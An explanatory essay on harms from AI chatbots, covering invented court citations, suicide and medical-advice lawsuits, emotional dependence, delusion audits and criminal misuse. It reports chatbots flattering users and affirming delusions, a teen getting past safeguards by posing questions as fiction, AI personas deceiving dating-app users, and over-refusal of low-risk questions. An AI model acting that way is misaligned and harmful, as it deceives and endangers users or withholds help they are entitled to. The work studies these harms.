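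If $h_m$ is 80% and $h_s$ is 10%, raising recognition from 50% to 99% cuts the risk from 45% to about 11%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from crises that the system has recognised, which better recognition can't reduce. The recommendation therefore suited the voice assistants of 2018 better than it suits a model that nearly always understands the user.

Evidence that fluent models could give unsafe advice was available by October 2020, when the French health technology company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. A simulated patient asked whether to commit suicide, and the model replied, "I think you should." Weidinger and colleagues cited the episode in their 2021 taxonomy. GPT-3 could write a convincing reply to almost anything, but nobody had yet trained it to handle questions about suicide.

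### Hallucination before ChatGPT

Chatbot researchers knew that their systems made things up, but treated this mainly as a flaw in the conversation. Google's instructions for scoring Meena, for example, put factual errors in the same category as confused replies. In April 2021, Facebook researchers led by Kurt Shuster reported that their chatbot hallucinated substantially less when it looked up relevant passages before replying, but their aim was to build a more knowledgeable conversation partner. A few months later, Dinan and colleagues listed the problems outside the scope of their safety paper. The list included biased performance, leaked data and energy use, but not ordinary false statements.

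The misinformation part of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy included material harm from false or poor information in fields such as medicine and law. They explained that a language model learns which statements are likely, and a likely statement may be false. Their examples included a wrong dose of medicine and wrong advice about whether someone may own a weapon.

That entry defined and explained the harm well, and it named law, the profession that soon produced the best-known cases. But it anticipated that false legal information would mislead the person who asked for it, whereas in those cases that person passed the information on to a judge.

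### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and fined the lawyers $5,000.

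Similar cases soon appeared in many countries. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about them. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so the database leaves out mere allegations and anything no court noticed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. According to Hicks, most involve people who represent themselves. A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

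The number of cases per quarter has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better models and tools, calling hallucinations "mostly a technical issue", and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Even so, the 2026 cases make up about 60% of the total since 2023. The quarterly counts also depend on how soon courts rule and how soon he learns of the rulings, so the fourth-quarter figure may rise.

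A fall in fake citations does not necessarily mean that other errors are falling as fast. Anyone can check whether a case exists, but Hicks points out that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client. Retrieving documents before answering, the kind of remedy Facebook tested in 2021, does not solve the whole problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that do this.

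Companies have also been held responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for travel after a death in the family. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada later argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

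There is little evidence that the case involved hallucination by a language model, though it is often cited as an example. Moffatt used the chatbot some weeks before ChatGPT came out, and the tribunal did not establish how the chatbot worked. It may have relied on a badly written script. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, so how the chatbot worked made no difference to liability.

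### Lawsuits over medical advice and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. The mother of a 14-year-old boy had filed a similar suit against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI in 2024.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him with a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a related allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

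OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, found similar information elsewhere, and got around the safeguards by pretending his questions were for a fictional character. It also argues that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

The two sides disagree about the cause of his death, but both accounts imply that the system often detected the danger, since it recommended help a hundred times. If the parents' account of the other replies is right, the main failure was in how the system responded after detecting the danger. Better understanding might still have helped it detect that the fictional character was a pretext. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering came two weeks after his death, so it cannot explain the replies his parents describe.

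Published evidence so far suggests the case is still far from a verdict. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered it to proceed together with similar lawsuits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 of them, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. In August, the judge now in charge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These steps organise the litigation but do not decide whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

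The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of these cases. Five of the eight concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so parental controls could have protected only the two youngest.

Other lawsuits resemble the medical scenarios of 2018 more closely. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a suit by a Florida pastor. He alleges that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

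If these allegations are true, both cases fit the 2021 definition of the Impostor effect almost exactly. Unlike Siri, however, these systems could discuss a drug or a symptom at length. Siri's alarm was obviously not a relevant response, and a more alert user might have asked again. A dosing schedule that looks professional gives the user much less reason to doubt it.

### How good the answers are

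Lawsuits are poor evidence of how often assistants give bad advice, because people rarely sue over good advice. Assistants look better in tests, at least when a model works alone. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o met 32% of the weighted criteria, and its newer model o3 met 60%. Physicians who tried to improve the newest models' answers generally could not. OpenAI designed the test and used one of its own models to grade the answers, but physicians wrote the criteria.

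People who rely on an assistant may still make poor decisions. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran an experiment much like Bickmore's, with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read a medical scenario, then said what might be wrong and where to seek help, such as from a family doctor or an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right place to seek help in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

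Participants often left out details that the model needed, as participants in Bickmore's study had done seven years earlier. The models also offered several possibilities, and people did not always pick the right one. Newer models than those in the Oxford experiment may be better at asking for missing information. But a high score on complete, well-written questions is weak evidence that patients will make safe decisions.

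Assistants have looked better when a clinician makes the final decision. In Kenya, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Bickmore and colleagues expected this difference in 2018. They thought clinicians could tolerate errors because, unlike patients, they could check the results.

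In a study published on the day the Raines sued, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions with the highest risk and always directly answered those with the lowest. Both were less consistent at the levels in between. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the questions at the second-highest risk level, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

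This is a good result on the clearest cases, and far better than Woebot's. But the researchers asked isolated questions, whereas Raine talked to ChatGPT for months. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. This weakness matters at ChatGPT's scale, since OpenAI estimated the same year that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

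### Would refusing the topic have worked?

Xu's stock response would have prevented some of the alleged harm, because a chatbot that declines every medical question cannot design a schedule for stopping epilepsy medication. In Bickmore's experiment, Alexa unintentionally came close to this behavior. It left people without an action to take in 92% of tasks, and only 1.4% of its tasks led to a potentially harmful action, compared with 20.9% for Siri.

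However, that comparison makes giving no answer look safer than it is, because the judges rated only the actions that people reported. Someone who gave up after five minutes counted as having come to no harm, even though doing nothing may kill a friend whose face is swelling and who cannot breathe. Across the three voice assistants, people gave up on 73 of the 125 emergency tasks.

Whether a refusal protects people therefore depends on what they do next. The Oxford results are the best argument for refusing, since people who used their ordinary sources did at least as well as those with an assistant. On that evidence, a refusal would not have left the average participant worse off. Refusing would do more harm if the model were better or the user had no good alternative. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and some of them cannot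 easily reach a doctor.

Users also lose more when today's assistants withhold medical advice than they did with the chatbots of 2020. BlenderBot had little useful medical knowledge, so withholding it made almost no difference to its users. The policy Xu and colleagues chose was sensible for that product, but it would remove one of the main uses of an assistant.

Avoiding sensitive topics would also have been hard to apply to the harms that followed. A request for help with a legal brief is not sensitive in the way a request for a diagnosis is, and a model can invent sources on any subject. Blocking all legal questions would turn away people who represent themselves, and Hicks notes that they often use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. A classifier that looks for medical advice may miss a question about suicide that a user presents as part of a story.

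A stock response may be a poor answer for someone in crisis. It avoids supplying dangerous information, but it can also end the only conversation in which the person has admitted to feeling suicidal. Referrals to a crisis line are better, though Adam Raine died by suicide after ChatGPT had, by OpenAI's count, given him more than 100 of them. Caution also made Gemini less useful in the RAND study, where it often declined to answer even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics.

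Researchers before 2022 had considered less drastic measures. Dinan and colleagues cited a World Economic Forum scheme with four levels of risk for health chatbots, with opening times at the lowest level and treatment plans at the highest. Bickmore and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a system limit users to a list of questions, so that developers could check every path in advance. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested rephrasing the user's question and warning the user not to act before talking to a physician, both of which leave the answer in place.

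Grading by risk suits assistants better than avoiding the whole topic. An assistant can explain what an epilepsy drug does, decline to plan a user's withdrawal from it, and tell them to call the doctor who prescribed it. It can withhold information about methods from a suicidal user but keep talking and urge them to contact someone who can help. Both responses require judging the particular user's situation, often over a long conversation, which a classifier that only recognises medical topics cannot do.

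## Attachment, dependence and delusion

An assistant can also hurt someone slowly, over months of friendly conversation in which no single reply would alarm a safety tester. Four separate problems can develop in such conversations:

- Anthropomorphism: the user treats the system as human-like, for example by crediting it with empathy.
- Overreliance: the user trusts its information or advice more than its accuracy justifies.
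- Emotional dependence: the user needs it for comfort or company so much that losing it causes distress, or that it crowds out other people.
- Reinforcement of a delusion: the conversation strengthens a false belief that the user holds firmly against the evidence, such as a belief in being under surveillance.

Attachment, dependence and delusion often occur together, but each can occur alone. The lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented relied on it too much, presumably without being attached to it. One Reddit user quoted by Rowe and colleagues missed a withdrawn model's tone but denied wanting an "AI friend". A person with a delusion may see the chatbot as a tool for decoding secret messages.

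Correcting users' beliefs about a chatbot may do little to prevent them from becoming attached to it. Dinan and colleagues cite advice that chatbots should be open about not being human. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, displayed a reminder that everything the characters say is made up, but many users still became attached to them.

### From ELIZA to Replika

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him write the program, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) quotes his later conclusion that short exposure to ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was describing anthropomorphism, the illusion that the program understood its users. He did not report that they lost touch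 with reality in any other way.

Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that fluent language may lead users to assume that a chatbot has other human traits, such as empathy and sound reasoning, and so to trust it too much. This can happen even when users know that the chatbot is not a person. The paper cites a 2012 experiment in which people responded more socially to a more human-like chatbot even though they knew it was a chatbot.

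"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) gives an invented example in which an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the model replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. The paper labelled this risk "anticipated" and described research on how people interact with powerful language agents as sparse. It also predicted that people would blame the chatbot instead of its developers. Air Canada later made a similar argument about its own chatbot before a tribunal.

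The paper's explanation is mostly about misplaced trust in a system's abilities. The only emotional harm it includes is disappointment when the system turns out to be unsuitable. Addiction comes up in a passage on privacy, about how a company might use the feelings people reveal to build "addictive applications". The passage doesn't discuss whether the conversation itself might be addictive.

Dinan and colleagues came closer to anticipating emotional dependence, although they set aside the subject of human-like relationships with chatbots after noting that these could be harmful or beneficial. They later imagined a companion chatbot for lonely people. Because it would always be available, it might create "an unhealthy reliance on a bot", make users less motivated to seek human company, and leave them less tolerant of other people's limited time and patience. Dinan and colleagues thus described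 both the harm and a plausible cause, but they gave the harm no category of its own and no test.

In a paper first posted in 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their companion chatbot XiaoIce had attracted 660 million users since its launch in 2014. They measured success by the average number of turns in a conversation, which had reached 23, and designed XiaoIce to maximise it over the long run. This average rises whether people keep chatting because they enjoy it or because they cannot stop. The paper warned that users might become addicted after chatting with XiaoIce for a very long time.

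Other researchers studied Replika, an app that offers each user an AI friend. In 2020, Vivian Ta and colleagues analysed 1,854 reviews and 66 survey responses, and found that users valued the app's company and the chance to talk without being judged. In 2021, Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had formed a friendship or romance with their Replika. Many started out of curiosity and came to trust it as they confided in it. Both studies mostly reached people who liked the app enough to keep using it, so they could easily have missed harm.

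Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health that Replika users had written on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Some users were dependent on the chatbot and felt obliged to look after it, as if it had needs. The study came out in December 2022, just after ChatGPT, but the posts were already public when Facebook's researchers were collecting offensive messages from crowdworkers for safety research. Dialogue safety papers seldom drew on research about companion apps, perhaps because that research appeared in journals on psychology and human-computer interaction.

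### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, grew directly out of early chatbot research. Its co-founder Daniel De Freitas had led Google's work on Meena and appears in the 2020 paper under the surname Adiwardana. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports a claim by families' lawyers that De Freitas and his co-founder, Noam Shazeer, left Google in 2021 because it refused to release a chatbot they had built.

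Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. She also alleged that the chatbot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and "even as a psychotherapist", according to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026).

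The last allegation matches Weidinger's example almost exactly. But the case was mainly about his attachment to a character from a fantasy series, and people don't turn to such characters because they think them qualified to give advice. The companion that Dinan and colleagues imagined is therefore the better match, although they did not mention children or suicide in connection with it.

In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are secret, and Nolan notes that the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google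 and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) mentions that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, which is consistent with either side's account.

Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. The lawyers suing the company also worried that the ban would suddenly cut off young people who had become dependent. Their concern was reasonable, since Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 Reddit posts about grief over a lost or altered AI companion, with a small spike when Character.AI introduced the ban. The largest spikes came in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o. One user wrote that their grief "lives in a little corner of my heart". A developer who has allowed users to become dependent can hurt them by cutting them off abruptly,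 so Rowe and colleagues recommend advance notice, a gradual withdrawal and a way to export old chats.

Character.ai announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links the filing to the families' lawsuits. Two years earlier, Google had paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders.

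A buyer called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai at auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that the sale includes 21 million user accounts. State regulators are opposing the deal ahead of a court hearing in December. Dinan and colleagues had worried about how a company might use users' intimate conversations with a companion chatbot, but did not consider that the company might be sold.

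### OpenAI's estimates

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or dependence. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages imply these numbers:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
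| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as an exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so the last row is meant to exclude people who simply enjoy chatting.

Such rare conditions are hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1% from errors alone, more than the estimate for psychosis. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures might change considerably as its methods improved. The figures are also not evidence that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will include many such people.

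OpenAI also tested two versions of GPT-5 on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. On mental health emergencies such as psychosis, the August version behaved as the company wanted in 27% of cases and the October version in 92%. On emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. The company wrote both the tests and the standard for passing them. Clinicians who judged answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the difference between 92% and 100% means little. The low scores for August are more informative, because OpenAI had released that version to the public.

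The company promised to add both subjects to the standard tests for new models. Developers had begun to measure emotional dependence and act on it, four years after Dinan and colleagues described it and well after the first lawsuit.

### Do chatbots make people lonely?

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier than light users, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. In a 2025 experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot.

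The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They did not assign the amount of use. Let $L_1$ be how lonely a person would be after heavy use, and $L_0$ how lonely the same person would be after light use. The average difference between heavy and light users is then

$$\underbrace{E[L_1 - L_0 \mid \text{heavy}]}_{\text{effect of heavy use}} + \underbrace{E[L_0 \mid \text{heavy}] - E[L_0 \mid \text{light}]}_{\text{difference they would have had anyway}}.$$

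The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes part of the second term. This adjustment does not account for people who lose a job or a partner in the second week and then both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier.

The randomly assigned conditions give better evidence of cause, and their results were mixed. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot, contrary to the assumption that intimate conversation creates dependence.

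Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The improvement also appeared day after day in a week-long study. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve the same caution as reports of harm, because the survey had no comparison group and some of the students might have recovered without the app.

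A chatbot can bring short-term relief and still lead to long-term dependence, because people have a reason to return to something that reliably makes them feel better. The prediction by Dinan and colleagues was about the longer term, and few experiments have tested it. The closest is the three-week study by Ibrahim's team, which randomly assigned people to assistants. The sycophantic assistant slightly lowered people's satisfaction with human company but not the time they spent in it. This modestly supports the idea that a companion makes people less tolerant of others, but it doesn't support the idea that a companion replaces them.

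Average effects could be small even if a minority suffered badly. Dinan and colleagues gave the example of a companion that comforts millions of people but harms "a handful", and observed that ethical theories would disagree about whether it was acceptable. The question is more pressing because many teenagers use companions. Nolan cites a July 2025 study by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly, but most of the experiments on loneliness recruited adults.

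### Reports of delusions

In the summer of 2025, newspapers began publishing many accounts of people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) collects such cases from the press and academic databases. In one, ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. In another, a man with no history of mental illness came to believe that he lived in a simulated world, and followed a chatbot's instructions to have "minimal interactions" with friends and family.

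The report describes itself as anecdotal, and coincidence could account for some of these cases. A 2019 review of studies from many countries put the rate of new psychotic disorders at 26.6 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 213,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users in 2025 would have developed such a disorder within a year, or about 4,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have talked to it while they were becoming ill.

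Medical records are more systematic than press reports. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38, about one in 1,400, whose use of chatbots appeared to have had harmful consequences, including worse delusions. The true number is probably higher, since clinicians record only what they hear about and few would have asked about chatbots. These records cannot show whether a patient would have become just as ill without the chatbot.

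A chatbot could still do serious damage to people who were already vulnerable, even if it never made a healthy person psychotic. It could, for instance, delay their treatment or encourage them to withdraw from the relatives who would have noticed the problem. A person who already suspects the neighbours of spying may be more likely to spend the night talking to a chatbot, and also more likely to get worse if it agrees. Researchers can test what a chatbot says to such a person much more easily than they can test what caused the illness.

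### Testing conversations of 20 turns

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ChatGPT encourages delusions, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Each conversation opened with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscience, and another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface (API) that developers use. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

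Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, followed by a fake internal denial. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

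The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and progressively less after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A test of only the first few replies would have favoured GPT-4o. A referral can also have no real effect. In one conversation, the simulated user kept sending messages while claiming to have called a crisis line, then to be in an ambulance, and then to have reached the hospital, and GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout.

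Results from the API did not reliably predict how the models behaved on the website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The API results also changed over time. In tests from August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but by early October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI had updated the model on October 3 to respond better to people in distress, so the reversal probably reflects the improvement the company measured itself.

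The audit is small, with only 14 conversations for each model and interface, and the two graders agreed only moderately. A language model playing a troubled person may not behave like one. The researchers also used temporary chats, which switch off ChatGPT's memory, and limited conversations to 20 turns, while real users in the reported cases often talked for far longer. Both choices probably made the test easier for the models. Still, the large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can reduce the problem considerably.

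### Was delusion foreseen?

Chatbot researchers foresaw emotional dependence, though only in a short passage, and wrote nothing comparable about delusions. Weizenbaum had used the word for something else. Dinan and colleagues warned that a chatbot might agree with harmful statements, and such agreement probably helps delusions grow, but they were thinking of hatred and self-harm. A statement such as "my neighbours are watching me" is neither offensive nor obviously dangerous, so a classifier trained on insults would have passed it and a sympathetic reply.

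The limitations of early chatbots only partly excuse the gap, because a case had occurred before ChatGPT existed. *Psychiatric Times* lists an incident in which Replika encouraged a plan to kill the Queen, but mistakenly describes this real case as a stress test. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion, which replied that it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin. A judge found that he had been psychotic and sentenced him to nine years in 2023. The messages became public only during the court case, so researchers could not have learned from them in 2021, but the messages show that a companion of that generation could give such replies.

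The first clear forecast came from a psychiatrist, Østergaard, who argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, though the user knows it isn't one, and he thought this contradiction might feed delusional thinking. He also suggested that not understanding how chatbots work leaves plenty of room for paranoia. His article appeared nine months after ChatGPT's release and nearly two years before the wave of press reports, when developers still had time to build tests.

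In 2021, chatbot researchers could have tested whether BlenderBot agreed with delusions by replacing the insults in Dinan's test for the Yea-sayer effect with common delusions. The change would have taken little work, although they would have needed clinicians' help to judge the replies. The test could not have shown how a shared delusion develops over weeks, because BlenderBot's memory was too short.

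## Deliberate misuse and harm done by agents

An assistant can harm people who have never talked to it. A swindler can have it write a letter in the style of the victim's sister, and a hacker can order an agent to break into a company's network. An agent can also do damage that nobody wanted. These harms differ in who intends them and in whether the model itself acts:

| Harm | Who intends it | Who or what carries it out | Example |
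|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of text | The user | A person, with text from the model | Sending a personalised scam email |
| Directed attack | The user | An agent | Breaking into a bank on a hacker's orders |
| Unrequested harm | Nobody | An agent | Deleting a live database while fixing a bug |

Dialogue safety researchers wrote little about deliberate misuse or harm done by agents. In their experiments, the user is usually someone the chatbot might hurt or someone trying to provoke it, and seldom a criminal who needs its help. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) summarises the dangers that Henderson and colleagues had in mind as "offensive or harmful effects to human interlocutors", meaning harm to the people talking to the system. A test for harm to the user would miss a pensioner who loses her savings to a machine-written letter, because she never took part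 in the conversation.

This focus suited the chatbots of 2020. BlenderBot's short memory would have made it of little use to someone who wanted to cause harm. GPT-3 was more useful for this, and researchers who studied large language models took misuse more seriously.

### Four malicious uses

Weidinger and colleagues listed malicious use as one of six risk areas and divided it into disinformation, fraud, malicious code, and surveillance and censorship. They labelled all four "anticipated", so these are forecasts.

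The most detailed record to compare them with is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers only users of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so it is good evidence of what people have tried but not of how often they try it.

**Disinformation.** Weidinger and colleagues thought that models might make disinformation cheaper, for example by producing hundreds of texts for a person to choose from. They also reported that some experts expected hired writers to remain cheaper, and that it was unclear whether propagandists had any financial reason to switch. They worried most that fake voices would create the appearance of a majority opinion.

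Propagandists did switch to AI assistants. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. A company in Istanbul sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics that managed about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic saw a request on the platform for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister, which is close to asking for a false majority. When Claude identified one document as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

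Most of these operations found hardly any audience. Anthropic rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. Of the eight influence operations with a published rating, seven scored 3 or less. The eighth scored 4 because a radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast its pro-Russian content every day. In general, such content had its widest genuine reach through state media, which already had an audience before they used Claude.

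This sample probably understates the danger, because Anthropic closed some operations before they could attract readers. But evidence from the platforms supports the same conclusion. Meta reported that during the major elections of 2024, AI-made content on elections, politics and social topics accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. So far, election disinformation written by language models has fallen short of the fears, at least in reach. Models made it cheaper to produce, but propagandists had mainly lacked readers who trusted them, and even a fake newspaper that publishes 100 articles a day still has to attract such readers.

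Weidinger and colleagues also expected disinformation to become interactive and personal, and warned that somebody could train a model on a person's messages to impersonate them. An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. The same operation built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Only a few people saw the messages, but reach is a poor measure of this danger because a contact in Iran who trusts the wrong account may risk arrest.

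**Fraud.** Weidinger and colleagues expected models to help scammers by personalizing messages and automating longer conversations, not by reducing the cost of sending emails, which was already almost nothing. Most scams at the time began with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim answered. A model that could handle a few more exchanges would identify gullible people without taking up a swindler's time.

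Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on a Chinese app studio's network of over 20 dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person, and users had to pay once they ran out of free messages. The studio advertised the service as fully human and instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated.

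The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three personas, mainly for video calls and other proof that the app was genuine. In the 2021 forecast, software would find the victims and human swindlers would manipulate them, but in this network the software did the manipulating.

No single exchange revealed the fraud, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Its replies were charming, so a reviewer checking them for offensive language would not have flagged them.

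The methods of fraud have therefore gone beyond the forecast. It is harder to establish whether the losses have too, since Anthropic gives no figure for them. Some of the largest known thefts also relied on faked faces and voices, which the taxonomy excluded. In early 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with imitations of his colleagues. Language models are probably better suited to fraud than to propaganda, because a swindler needs only a few people to respond and chatbots are best at private conversation.

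**Malicious code.** In 2021, programs written by a model still needed a person to correct them. Weidinger and colleagues expected this to change and thought that coding tools might then produce malware or software for autonomous weapons. They cited a warning from the developers of a GPT-3-based coding tool about polymorphic malware, which alters its features to avoid detection.

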